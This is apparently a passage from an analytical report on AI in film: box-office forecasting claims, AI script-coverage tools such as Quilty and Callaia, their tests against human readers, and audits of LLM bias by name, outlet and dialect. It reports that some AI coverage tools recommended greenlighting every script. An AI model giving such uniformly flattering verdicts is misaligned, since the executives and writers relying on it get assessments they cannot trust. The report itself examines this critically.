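With full information, the middle-sized model picked the top film 7% less often than the baseline but identified 25% more of the top three films. The smallest model picked the top film 84% less often, apparently because it handled the long prompt poorly.

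The 17% deficit is an unfair measure of how well the largest model judges a story, because the baseline had the cast, crew and awards data in every comparison and the model had less information. The rise to 28% shows how much the model's choices depended on information about who was involved.

The paper reports only relative gains, not the underlying success rates. The baseline put the top film first twice as often as a random order did. If each list had ten films, a random order would put the top film first 10% of the time, the baseline 20%, and the largest model about 26%, so the largest model would still miss nearly three times out of four.

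The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. Agah and colleagues reasonably chose the version of BERT that was better at finding the top three films. But they also tested a version that used only the synopsis. On the measure behind the 28% figure, that model, though much smaller and older, did about as well as the largest Llama model with full information. It picked the top film about 2.7 times as often as a random order, compared with about 2.6 times for Llama, assuming both tests used the same lists.

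The number of lists used is also unclear. The percentages could come from a test in which the baseline picked the top film six times and the largest model seven or eight times, or from a larger test.

Comcast's study did not test greenlighting, because every film on its lists had already been chosen, financed and finished. The company wanted to know which new releases to promote before it had enough viewing data, and its researchers suggest that editors could use the rankings to find films they might otherwise overlook. That use is sensible because promoting the wrong film for a week does little harm.

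Xie reports that a program classified 5,840 films from 2004 to 2024 as successes or failures with 96% accuracy, and suggests using it from script evaluation onward. But its inputs include about 300,000 audience reviews, which do not exist until people have seen the film. When Xie removed the parts of the program that modelled audience sentiment and the spread of information, accuracy fell to about 65%.

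### ScriptBook and the 22 flops

The best-known commercial claim comes from ScriptBook, a script-analysis company. The Star's *Artificial Intelligence could one day determine which films get made* (2018) reports a festival talk by ScriptBook's founder, Nadira Azermai. Sony Pictures released 62 films from 2015 to 2017, and 32 of them lost money. Azermai said that ScriptBook's software identified 22 of those 32 as failures from their scripts, and that Sony could have saved a lot of money by using it.

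The same numbers had appeared a year earlier with a different description. No Film School's *Can AI Predict a Movie's Success?*, written in April 2017, quotes ScriptBook's website on an analysis of 62 films from 2014–15 that "were approved by studios". The software would have rejected 22 of the 32 films that lost money. Two separate tests seem very unlikely to have given identical results. If there was only one, it can't have covered all of Sony's releases up to the end of 2017, because ScriptBook had published the result by that April.

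Other accounts give different details. Digital Trends' *Flop or not?* quotes Azermai describing a test on American films from 2014 to 2016. Mastrini (2018), who attended the festival talk, gives the figure as 22 of 30 failures in *GoCritic! Industry*.

Even if the number is right, its value depends on how many of the 30 successful films the software would also have rejected, because rejecting all 62 scripts would have caught every flop.

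| Successful films also rejected | Total rejected | Share of rejected films that lost money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 100% |
| 8 | 30 | 73% |
| 15 | 37 | 59% |
| 21 | 43 | 51% |

Since 52% of all the films lost money, about 52% of scripts rejected at random would be flops. The software would do only slightly better than this if it rejected 15 successful films, and no better if it rejected 21. Eliashberg and colleagues' 2007 program put 61% of the better films in the wrong group. At that rate, the software would reject about 18 successful films, and 55% of the films it rejected would be flops.

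The 2018 reports of the talk leave this number out. No Film School reported that the software approved all 30 successful films, but Azermai told Digital Trends only that it had approved "a big share" of the profitable ones.

Huawei's *Artificial Intelligence Could One Day Determine Which Films Get Made*, an abridged reprint of an article from the trade paper *Variety*, reports that 84% of the scripts ScriptBook approves succeed, three times the human rate. Neither figure fits the test. The software's success rate there was at most 75%, which it would reach if it rejected only the 22 flops and approved the other 40 films, 30 of which succeeded. The studios' own success rate was 30 out of 62, or 48%, well above the 28% that the claim implies.

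The software may also have been trained on the films used to test it. According to No Film School, ScriptBook trained it on scripts of films released between 1970 and 2016, a period that includes all of 2014–15 and most of 2015–17. The company may have removed the 62 test films first, but none of these accounts mentions this. If it didn't, the test partly measured memorization of the training data, and a perfect record on the successful films would be much less surprising.

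ScriptBook's better evidence is a forecast made while *Passengers* was in pre-production. Its software predicted that the film would take $118 million in the US, and it took just over $100 million. The forecast was impressively close, but it covers only one film, which the company chose to publicise. Whether the film succeeded also depends on the measure used. It did not recover its $110 million budget in the US, but it took nearly $300 million worldwide.

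### Scripts with no results

ScriptBook and other forecasting models can learn only from scripts that became films. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determined which cases have a known outcome. In film, those cases are a small minority. Writers register more than 15,000 screenplays a year with the Writers Guild of America, while the US produces about 700 films, according to figures in a 2007 paper by Eliashberg and colleagues.

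Suppose studios make slow, talkative dramas only when a famous director wants to film them, and most of those dramas do well. A program trained only on scripts and revenues would learn that slow, talkative scripts make money. If a studio used it on thousands of submissions, the program would recommend slow, talkative scripts that have no famous director. Testing the program on past films would not reveal this mistake, because all the slow, talkative ones had famous directors.

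Eliashberg and colleagues recognise the problem but consider it less serious in their case, because only readers' intuitions had guided past choices and revenues still varied widely. But intuition can be systematic, and if readers consistently reject a certain type of script, the data will contain few films of that type, even if the revenues of the other films vary widely.

Studios could learn a little from scripts that one company rejected and another made. Several studios passed on *Star Wars* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark* before Twentieth Century Fox and Paramount made them. A forecaster could collect many such cases and check whether its program would have recommended rejecting them. This would still leave out scripts that every company rejected. Readers' verdicts exist for many of those and can be used to test AI script readers such as Callaia and Quilty, but these verdicts are opinions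 and don't show how the films would have performed.

### What a lost hit costs

Accuracy counts every film equally, although a hit can earn far more than a flop loses. NYU Stern, the business school where one of Eliashberg's co-authors worked, puts the return on investment of an unsuccessful film at close to −50% and that of a hit at more than 200%. If all films cost the same, rejecting one hit cancels the savings from avoiding four flops. Rejecting a film that returned 677%, as the best in the 2007 sample did, would cancel the savings from avoiding 13.

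On these figures, avoiding the 22 flops in ScriptBook's claim would save the equivalent of 11 budgets. If the software also rejected six hits that would each have returned 200%, the studio would lose 12 budgets and end up worse off, even though 79% of the rejected films would have been flops. Many of the 30 successful films probably earned less than 200%, so it may take more than six rejected hits to cancel the savings. It could take fewer if one of them was a blockbuster.

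The biggest hits may be the hardest to predict, because they often differ from earlier films. Vault, a forecasting company that used 30 years of data on revenues, budgets, audiences and casting, told Fortune (2017) that about 75% of its predictions came "pretty close" to films' opening revenues. It missed the success of the horror satire *Get Out* after underestimating the film's social media buzz, which a studio could not have measured when deciding whether to make the film.

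Executives may still prefer a tool that flags likely flops. According to Follows, who analyses film industry data, studios get their most reliable income from distribution fees and other uses of their films, which encourages executives to avoid losing money on any one film. An executive may also have to explain a flop to the board, whereas nobody can prove that a rejected script would have been a hit.

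### Forecasts as an aid to budgeting

The case for forecasting is stronger once people have chosen a project and need to decide how much to spend on it. Cinelytic, the platform that Warner Bros agreed to use, works mainly at this stage. Fortune (2020) describes it as a project management system with a forecasting algorithm, and notes that it does not screen scripts for potential hits such as *Joker*.

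In one example from Eliashberg and colleagues' 2010 study, an independent production company gave them two scripts that it planned to film, and their program produced a range of possible US revenues for each.

| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $15 million | $50 million |
| Median forecast | $11.9 million | $54.3 million |
| Average forecast | $19.4 million | $87.2 million |
| 90% range | $0.6–39.1 million | $2.8–182.9 million |
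| Revenue needed to recover the budget, if the company keeps 55% | $27.3 million | $90.9 million |

The last row, calculated from the paper's own assumption, shows that both films would probably lose money in US cinemas. Even the average forecasts are below break-even. The ranges are far too wide to identify a hit or a flop, but they show producers the need to secure overseas or home-viewing deals before filming, and they give investors a realistic idea of how much they could lose. The researchers also used the ranges to divide a hypothetical $10 million between the two films, and recommended putting at least $5.5 million into Script B.

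The forecasts are less helpful for deciding whether to reduce a film's budget. In this study, a film with half the budget of another typically earned about 47% less, which suggests that cutting a budget would hardly improve the return. But that figure compares different films, and studios spend the most on projects they already expect to do well. Follows argues that films costing over $200 million flop only 31% of the time because studios reserve such budgets for material with a guaranteed audience. Halving the budget of a particular film might reduce its revenue by much less than 47%, or it might ruin the film.

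Using forecasts for budgeting avoids much of the selective labels problem, because the program assesses the kind of project that studios do make. A bad forecast may lead to the wrong budget, but it doesn't remove the script from consideration, and the studio eventually learns the result. If the studio records each forecast before filming starts, it can count how many films fall within their 90% ranges. About 18 out of 20 should. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow and the studio is taking more risk than it thinks.

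## AI script readers: studio use and side-by-side tests

Companies use AI script readers before the budget forecasts, when they are deciding which scripts deserve an executive's time. A mistake at this stage can end a script's chances.

### Who uses AI coverage

The best-documented user is WME, a talent agency. Its agents and assistants use a tool called ScriptSense to sort submissions and keep track of clients' work, according to RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI*, which summarises reporting by *Variety*. The more low-ranked scripts the agents leave unopened, the more ScriptSense works as a filter rather than an aid to their judgment.

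Gene Maddaus, who reported the story, said on Variety's podcast *AI Vs. Script Readers* (2025) that studios were not yet using AI coverage in any formal way, but that agencies and independent producers definitely were. AI companies claim that studio story analysts use it secretly. That may well be true, but these companies benefit if their products seem unavoidable.

The producer Erik Barmack writes in *AI Script Coverage* that many large production companies already use these tools, and that some also use them for casting and marketing decisions. His own small company covers about ten scripts a week with AI, which he estimates saves three hours a script, or 1,500 hours a year. This estimate assumes that somebody would otherwise have covered all ten, but a company that small might have left some unread.

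Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Paramount was testing AI tools for evaluating scripts and analysing projects at an early stage. According to RightsTech's *Paramount Tests AI Tools in Development as Cost Pressures Mount*, executives wanted help with rising costs and uncertain demand, and the studio was not presenting the tools as a replacement for creative judgement. The work described by Phil Wiser, Paramount's chief technology officer, goes well beyond coverage because it can include modifying scripts. IF Magazine quotes him as saying that teams bring in hundreds or thousands of scripts, which they have to summarise and "then maybe modify" to see what is interesting.

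Warner Bros. is harder to classify. Its 2020 deal with Cinelytic was for help with budgets and release plans, not creative decisions, but Zalipour also describes it as taking some of the guesswork out of greenlighting. A greenlight commits a sum of money, so software that influences the sum also influences the greenlight, even if it never evaluates the script.

Cinelytic launched its script reader, Callaia, four years after the deal, so the deal is not evidence that Warner Bros. uses AI coverage. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Cinelytic Launches AI Tool That Scans Scripts* mentions Cinelytic's partnerships with Sony Pictures and Warner Bros., but a studio can buy one of the company's products without using another.

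### Making a film 20 times

David Ellison's company, Skydance, now runs both Paramount and Warner Bros. At a finance conference in March 2026, he suggested that AI could let a studio make a film "15 times, 20 times", show the versions to audiences and learn what works. Barmack (2026), who reports the remark in *David Ellison's AI Plan*, expects every union and director to oppose such a system and thinks AI will change the company's back office first. Skydance declined to comment.

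This would be audience testing, not script reading, but it would still change who decides. Executives would commit to a premise and leave much of the choice between versions to test audiences.

It would also create a statistical problem. If a studio tests 20 equally good versions, and each version's average rating out of 100 has a standard error of three points, the highest-rated version will score about 5.6 points above its true level on average, purely by luck. The studio would have to test the winner again on a new audience to find out whether it was really better.

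Ellison was more cautious on an earnings call in November. *AI Slop War* (Strange, 2026) reports that he called AI "a tool for artists" that would never replace them, and argued that cheaper production would let studios take more risks. As an example, he said *The Terminator*, which cost $4 million, would cost $60–70 million to remake shot for shot today. Few studios would now risk that much on a little-known director's original idea. If AI lowered the cost, it could change which films get a greenlight even if it were never used to read scripts. But Skydance has $80 billion of debt and might prefer to keep the savings.

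### From upload to verdict

Most AI script readers add fairly little to the general LLM they run on. Maddaus describes teams of three or four people who build an interface for screenplays on top of a model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama.

A Callaia user uploads a script and pays $79. The software assesses the premise, originality, dialogue, structure, logic, tone, conflict and pacing. It then writes a summary for producers and directors, describes the characters for actors and estimates a budget. According to LAist's *AI worries are spreading throughout Hollywood*, the report runs to more than 35 pages and includes comparable films, casting suggestions and a cinema release plan. LAist calls the tool promising but finds its casting and release advice limited.

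Quilty, which launched in 2026, puts more weight on a single score. It provides the score for free within about ten minutes and charges $49.99 for a report of about 40 pages. According to Variety's *Quilty, Giovanni Entertainment Strike Preferred-Look Deal*, 12 AI models assess a script's story craft, market viability, cultural resonance and feasibility, and the software combines the results into a score out of 100. The average score is 62.4.

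The score leads to a verdict. In published trials, scripts that scored 63 and 64.8 needed "further development", those that scored from 69 to 71 got a "conditional green light", and one that scored 72.7 got a full green light. Less than two points separated the highest conditional green light from the full one. If a script's score changes by two points when it is uploaded again, the verdict could depend on which upload an executive sees.

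The term "greenlight" also implies a stronger endorsement than ordinary coverage gives. It means that a studio should pay for the film, whereas a story analyst's "recommend" means only that an executive should read the script.

### The Editors Guild's comparison

Maddaus names ScriptSense, Greenlight Coverage, Avail and ScreenplayIQ among the AI tools for script coverage. The most relevant test came from the Editors Guild, which represents film editors and the full-time story analysts who write coverage. In 2025, its Emerging Technology Committee sponsored a study that compared human and AI coverage and scored the reports on each part of the job.

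| Part of the coverage | Result for the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Logline | As good as a professional's, perhaps better |
| Summary | Passable, but probably not as good |
| Notes and critical judgement | Much worse |

The script-reading tools did worst at judging whether a script had anything new in it. Good notes require that judgment, whereas a summary can be checked against the script. LLMs were similarly more reliable at finding news leads than at judging them.

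The AI tools' coverage was also far too positive. Catoline reports in *Facing the Future*, an article in the guild's own magazine, that the tools recommended greenlighting every script. "AI never passed on anything," said Alegre Rodriquez, a story analyst on the committee. Because the recommendation was always the same, an executive with 40 scripts for the weekend could not use it to rule any out.

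The testers' own jobs were at stake. Rodriquez told CineMontage (2024) that mergers had already shrunk story departments and put people out of work. This stake is a reason for caution about the finding that humans wrote much better notes, since the quality of notes is a matter of opinion and professional readers may prefer the kind they write themselves. It gives less reason to doubt the logline result, which went against the testers' interests. The count of verdicts is also hard to distort, but its meaning depends on the scripts, since recommending everything would be a smaller fault if most of them were good.

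Neither Catoline's article nor Maddaus's interview gives the number of scripts or indicates whether the graders knew which reports came from software. If they knew, the comparison of notes is fairly weak evidence. I would still be inclined to believe the direction of the gap, because users of LLMs often complain of excessive praise, but I wouldn't estimate its size.

### Four famous scripts

The guild's main complaint does not apply to Quilty, which also gives low scores. TheWrap tested whether Quilty gives low scores to the right films by uploading the scripts of four films whose results were already known.

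| Film | Quilty score | Budget | Total gross | Gross as a multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | $15 million | $2.3 million | 0.15 |
| *Barbie* | 70 | $130–145 million | $1.44 billion | 10–11 |
| *Sinners* | 69 | $100 million | $369 million | 3.7 |
| *Die Hard* | 63 | $28 million | over $140 million | 5 |

*Christy*, a boxing biopic and the only flop in the group, got the highest overall score. That score includes cultural resonance, so it is not purely a prediction of revenue, but the commercial viability score was no better, with *Christy* getting 61 and *Barbie* 57.

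The report on *Sinners* also misjudged the writing. It called the dialogue clunky and compared the script to the work of a "Tarantino wannabe", although the script went on to win an Oscar. That remark came from a section headed "Brutally Honest Review", and a model instructed to be brutal will find something to criticize harshly. The tools in the guild's test were too generous and this one was too harsh, which suggests that the tone of AI coverage depends heavily on how the vendor sets up the tool.

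Some of the advice hardly seemed to depend on the script. Quilty suggested the same director, Brett Ratner, for cheaper versions of *Christy*, *Barbie* and *Sinners*, three very different films. Its suggestions improved when TheWrap ignored the budget limit. TheWrap found the production advice more useful, and the recommended budgets of $12 million for *Christy* and $145 million for *Barbie* were close to what the films cost.

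Four scripts are enough to show that a high Quilty score does not guarantee a hit and to document particular misreadings, but far too few to measure how often the tool is wrong. A program that ranked four films at random would get the order exactly right one time in 24, or about 4% of the time, and would put *Christy* first 25% of the time. The top three scores were also so close that Quilty barely distinguished between those films.

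TheWrap acknowledges that it had no strict method. It chose *Christy* because the film had failed, and a film that fails badly despite a decent script makes a script reader look unreliable. Quilty also assumed a release in 2027 or 2028, which put *Die Hard*, a 1988 film, at a disadvantage.

TheWrap concluded, "Score one for the humans," but no human reader took part in the test. The people who financed *Christy* had presumably liked the script too. To compare Quilty with human readers, TheWrap would have needed coverage that analysts wrote before the films came out.

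### Two scores for *John Wick*

No Film School ran a similar trial with *John Wick*, which scored 64.8, and *Hit Man*, which scored 72.7. Its reviewer had first uploaded some of his own unproduced scripts and found that Quilty misread whole set pieces, a mistake no human reader or other AI service he had tried had made. The *John Wick* report put the end of the first act on page 16, where the reviewer saw only the event that starts the plot. It also listed the same proofreading errors more than once.

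These factual mistakes are more damaging than the scores. People can disagree about whether *John Wick* deserves 65 or 85, but coverage that gets the story wrong is no use to an executive who hasn't read the script.

The reviewer, who says at the start that AI coverage doesn't work, overstates one conclusion. He writes that anyone relying on Quilty would have missed two very commercial films, but Quilty recommended *Hit Man* for a greenlight. His criticism of its warning that audiences would be tired of true crime by 2028 is better supported, because Quilty made that prediction confidently without showing a basis for it.

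The trial also casts doubt on Quilty's claim to assess scripts blind. Its co-founder Daniel Wood told TheWrap that the software removes identifying information so that reviews and box-office results cannot affect the assessment. Yet Quilty's report on *John Wick*, submitted under its working title *Scorn*, treated the script partly as an original film and partly as a late sequel in the *John Wick* series. A model trained on text about a famous film may still recognise the plot after the title is removed. That knowledge should have raised the scores of the hits, so it cannot explain why the scores were low.

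The reviewer then had Google's Gemini write a prompt that imitated Quilty's reports, and used it on the same script. This time *John Wick* scored 85.2, with 95 for commercial viability. Gemini predicted a "franchise starter", a phrase the prompt had given as an example. It also suggested making the hero, who is in his early sixties in the script, younger, as the filmmakers did when they cast Keanu Reeves. That would be an excellent note on an unknown script, but Gemini's training data probably included information about the finished film.

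However, all six films in the two trials scored above Quilty's average of 62.4. Their own average was 68.4, though *Die Hard* beat Quilty's average by less than a point. The software may therefore be able to tell professional scripts from weaker submissions, even if it can't rank the professional ones. That would be useful to a company with many unsolicited scripts.

### What the makers of *Come Together* objected to

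Zalipour, who co-wrote the film *Come Together*, used it to study how this sort of analysis affects a script's writers. Largo.ai gave the film's writers charts and forecasts instead of written notes. Zalipour raises three concerns, drawing on a journal, field notes, interviews and successive drafts.

She calls the first "creative flattening", the reduction of particular characters to types that resemble those in earlier films. For three racist New Zealand characters, Largo.ai suggested actors from Pacific Island and American backgrounds, apparently because of their build and shaved heads. For a nurse of European descent, it suggested foreign actors of the right age who had played nurses before. These suggestions fit the characters' surface features but not their purpose in the story.

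Another of Zalipour's examples is less convincing. Largo.ai rated the script about 14% horror and 6% science fiction, and she objects that it contains neither. But the genre figures add up to about 170%, so they can't be shares of a whole. If they are closer to separate probabilities, a low figure for horror is roughly right.

Her second concern is formulaic feedback. Software that compares a script with past successes may push writers to imitate them, and if many writers follow the same advice, films will become more alike. The worry is reasonable, but the case gives it only limited support. The films that Largo.ai considered similar included *Ida*, *Incendies* and *Mr. Turner*, which are not typical blockbusters. The reports also didn't show how the revenue forecast would change if the writers shortened the first act or took the casting advice. Zalipour inferred the pressure to conform,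 and the team did not give in to it.

The third concern is that the reports missed subjects central to the film. They contained nothing about race, migration or the portrayal of a Muslim refugee in Christchurch, except that they listed English and Arabic among the languages the lead actress might need.

Largo.ai, which the team used in 2022 and 2023, was not a generative AI tool. Newer tools produce plenty of comments about representation. Quilty's report on *Hit Man* predicted online arguments about feminism and the police, which the reviewer thought had little to do with the script. So an LLM may comment on the issues Largo.ai missed without adding any insight.

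Zalipour found some of the output useful. A chart of when each character appeared helped her follow their development, and the audience and revenue figures could have helped the producers pitch the film. The team already knew most of the rest.

### The case for AI coverage

Defenders' strongest argument is that a studio may receive thousands of scripts, far more than its analysts can cover, and a passable summary of every script could be better than careful notes on a tenth of them. Script Magazine's *The Case of The Incredible Shrinking Story Department…* reports that many companies have cut or closed their story departments and rely on assistants instead. Without AI coverage, then, a script may be read by a tired assistant or not at all.

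They also argue that software is more consistent than human readers. No Film School's *Finally Get Script Feedback In Just a Few Minutes*, a promotional article for Greenlight Coverage, gives the example of a reader who rejects a good script because they dislike war stories. Human readers do differ, as the three in Eliashberg and colleagues' 2010 study did.

The article's claim that a computer's response is "always" objective is too strong. A model's biases come from its training and instructions, and it can apply a bad standard consistently. Two sets of AI coverage also differed by 20 points on *John Wick*. An analyst's dislike of war stories affects only the scripts that analyst reads, but the same bias in a popular tool would affect every company that used it.

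Writers without agents or connections can also use Quilty, since anyone can buy a report for $50. Quilty has a leaderboard for high-scoring scripts, and a deal with Giovanni Entertainment that could put them in front of a buyer. Its co-founder Simon Horsman calls this "truly democratization at work". The leaderboard had about a dozen scripts when the deal was made.

A score helps a writer only if buyers trust it. No Film School's reviewer points out that a high score on the Black List, a script-hosting service, matters because an experienced person gave it. FutureParty's *Hollywood screenwriters gatekeep AI* describes Gauntlet, which charges $380 for assessments by at least seven human readers, including analysts, executives and professional writers. Gauntlet is better for many purposes, but it costs more than seven times as much.

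AI coverage carries little risk for a new writer who wants a quick opinion on a draft, because the writer can ignore a bad note. The risk is greater at a studio, where a writer whose script is rejected may never see the coverage or get a chance to correct it.

Story analysts doubt that better models will overcome AI's basic limits as a script reader. Holly Sklar, who reads for Warner Bros., told CineMontage that AI can compare a script with the advice in screenwriting books but can't root for a character as an audience does. A reader at Sony argued that software trained on earlier work can't recognise something new. For a studio, though, it matters more whether a model can predict how audiences will feel about a character than whether it has feelings itself, and researchers can test those predictions.

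### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use scripts that could not be in any model's training data, which rules out produced films. Unproduced scripts from the past few months would work, with their writers' permission. An experienced analyst, an assistant and several current AI tools would each write coverage of every script.

An editor would give all the coverage the same format and length, since a 35-page report would reveal its source. The judges would be executives and writers who didn't know who or what had produced each report. Neither vendors nor story analysts should grade the results, though both could help choose the criteria. A separate checker would count factual errors about the plot.

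The test would also need to be much larger than the press trials. If judges preferred the human notes 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 comparisons, each with a different script, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers need a different standard for verdicts, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. They could compare each tool's verdicts with those of a panel of readers like Gauntlet's, then compare one analyst's verdicts with the same panel's to see how much disagreement is normal among professionals. At Gauntlet's price, panels for 200 scripts would cost $76,000.

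The rate of agreement with the panel would be a misleading measure. If the panel recommended only ten of the 200 scripts, a tool that rejected everything would match its decisions 95% of the time. The tools in the guild's test, which recommended everything, would match only 5% of the time but would find all ten of the panel's choices. The researchers should report how many of the panel's choices each tool found and how many other scripts it recommended. They should also include extra scripts that the panel liked, because ten are too few for a reliable estimate.

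The researchers should run every script through each tool several times to see how often its verdict changes. Because notes are meant to improve a script, the researchers could also randomly assign writers either human or AI notes, then ask new readers to compare the drafts from before and after the rewrite.

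## Audits for bias in the selection of stories and scripts

A tool can agree with human readers most of the time and still give some writers lower scores than others for equally good work. Researchers look for this with paired audits, in which they give a model the same text twice, change one feature, such as the author's name, and compare the scores. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) explains that if only the author's gender or university changes on an academic paper, the content cannot account for a difference in the rating.

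### A worked example

Suppose a company uploads six scripts to an AI reader twice, once with a well-known writer's name on the title page and once with an unknown writer's. The scores, out of 100, are invented.

| Script | Well-known name | Unknown name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 71 | 3 |
| B | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| C | 81 | 79 | 2 |
| D | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| E | 71 | 67 | 4 |
| F | 49 | 47 | 2 |

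The average gap is two points, with a standard error of about 0.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the company had compared six scripts by well-known writers with six different scripts by unknown ones, the standard error would have been about 6.6, because scripts vary so much in quality. Chance could then easily have produced a two-point gap.

A two-point difference matters for scripts near a cutoff. If executives open only scripts that score 70 or more, the name changes the outcome only for script E.

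A careful auditor runs each version several times because scores can change between uploads. Some features are hard to change in isolation. A name may suggest a writer's sex, ethnicity and age at once, and rewriting dialogue in another dialect also changes its wording.

### Outlets, authors and genres in the news

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites. The models correctly labelled 85% to 97% of the sites NewsGuard rated unreliable but did worse with those it rated reliable. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of the reliable sites unreliable. All six models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones.

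This was not a paired audit, so the right-leaning and left-leaning sites differ in more than their politics. The result also depends on NewsGuard's own ratings being even-handed. The models could apparently rate most sites from reputation alone, since their ratings were nearly as good when Loru and colleagues gave them only a site's web address. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77.

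That is a problem for an outlet with no reputation yet. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024), an earlier audit of eight models, found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information. Declining is the honest response, but a newsroom tool that dropped every unrated source would exclude new local sites.

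Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested the effect of an outlet's name separately from the effect of its content. They took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event, and asked models to choose one article for each. They hid the outlets' names in some runs, showed them in others, and swapped them in others, so that a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

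Outlets' names had a large effect on which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose right-leaning articles more often when the articles were labelled with the name of one of those outlets. Other researchers had therefore attributed to political content some skew against right-leaning articles that was in fact a preference for particular outlets. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

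Khan and colleagues also paired stories with the same content under different outlets' names and asked the models which had higher journalistic standards. That test probably exaggerates the effect of the name, because nothing else distinguishes the stories. The AllSides test is closer to an editor's job because its articles differed in content. Even there, relying on an outlet's name can be reasonable, since some outlets check their facts more carefully and an editor short of time would take that into account. But the models sometimes relied only on the form of the name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck.

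An author's stated nationality can also affect a model's ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. With no author given, average agreement was above 90%. All four models agreed less when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by 14 for Grok 2 and by about three for OpenAI's o3-mini.

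In one case, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. An opinion editor might well find an article by that person more newsworthy for the same reason. The study measured agreement, not newsworthiness, but a newsroom that asked a model whether submissions were "convincing" could introduce the same bias.

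Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested how often four recent models called genuine stories fake. The error rate was higher for entertainment news than for hard news by 10.1 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8.8 points with GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap. A newsroom that used either of the first two models to filter out fake stories would lose a larger share of its genuine entertainment stories than of its genuine hard news.

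### Editors are not neutral either

None of this shows that software is more biased than the editors it would assist, because there is no neutral selection of news to compare either with. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own tool in *Media Bias Detector*, so the tool compares the ten large publishers it tracks with each other and with their own past coverage. It measures selection bias, or how much attention each publisher gives a subject, separately from framing bias, or the tone and political lean of its articles.

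A single label for an outlet can hide differences between topics. In an example from Wang and colleagues, *The Wall Street Journal* seems neutral overall but leans more Republican on immigration and slightly more Democratic on the environment. But the tool relies on an LLM to label the articles, and the people who check the labels see the model's answer first, which makes checking quicker but risks automation bias.

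Newsrooms differ even more in which events they cover. Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, grouped 8,358 articles from 124 Albanian news sources into 3,551 events. Only 1,340 (38%) appeared in more than one source. The true overlap is probably higher, because the software matched articles by their wording and may have split some events in two, and because the collection held only 23 articles from the median source. Still, a model that picked different stories from one Albanian editor would often differ from that editor no more than another editor would.

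The choice of human baseline can also make a tool look better than it is. Loru and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to judge Italian news sites by the same steps as an AI agent. The volunteers rated unreliable sites reliable about as often as they did reliable ones, so the agent compared well with them even though it rejected many reliable sites. But the volunteers were not journalists, and they had 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session. A fairer study would give working editors the AllSides articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Each editor would have to see only one version of each article, since people remember what they have read.

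### Writers' names and writers' language

The closest tests of whether a writer's name affects a model's judgement come from academic peer review, where reviewers also read long, specialised texts and recommend only some of them. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) covers more than 1,000 economics papers. According to the summary in *Prestige over merit* (2025), the models could distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones, but they rated papers higher under the names of top male authors and elite institutions than the same papers without names. *Prestige over merit* also describes an audit of nine models in which a prestigious affiliation had a strong and consistent effect, while the effects of gender were smaller and varied by model.

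By contrast, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that two models' average scores differed by no more than 0.06 points between prestigious, obscure and hidden authors. *Prestige over merit* also cites a hiring audit in which recent models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, perhaps because developers had trained them to avoid the opposite bias. A studio therefore can't assume the size or direction of any bias in the model it uses.

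Language is harder to separate from the work. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and incoherence. They gave the African American English versions worse ratings. The gap grew when they rated both versions together, and also when the prompt named the dialect.

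This matters for scripts because dialogue is often in dialect, and because choosing between submissions usually means comparing them. But unlike a tweet, a line of dialogue represents a character rather than its author, so tests on tweets can't show whether a model would mark down a script set in Atlanta for "incoherent" dialogue or recognise the dialogue as authentic.

The bias may come partly from how developers train LLMs. During training, a second program called a reward model scores the LLM's answers, and the LLM learns to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American English, and often scored those texts below equivalents in mainstream English.

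Non-native writers face a similar penalty. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated non-native writing lower for competence and warmth without any information about the writer. Human raters showed much the same pattern, with the largest penalty for fluency, so the models seem to have reproduced a human bias here.

Language bias could also affect a streaming company that uses AI to compare scripts from several countries. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), models comparing two texts in different languages tend to favour the one in a major language. When both texts are in the same language, the models judge more accurately in European languages than in African ones, and the difference is larger for cultural subjects.

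There is little evidence on bias between film genres. *CML-Bench* (2025) reports that its automated scoring system gave consistently high marks to good screenplays in every genre. This is reassuring about good scripts, but a system could do the same and still score mediocre horror lower than mediocre drama. The comparison with human raters used excerpts from only five films.

### Do models prefer AI-written text?

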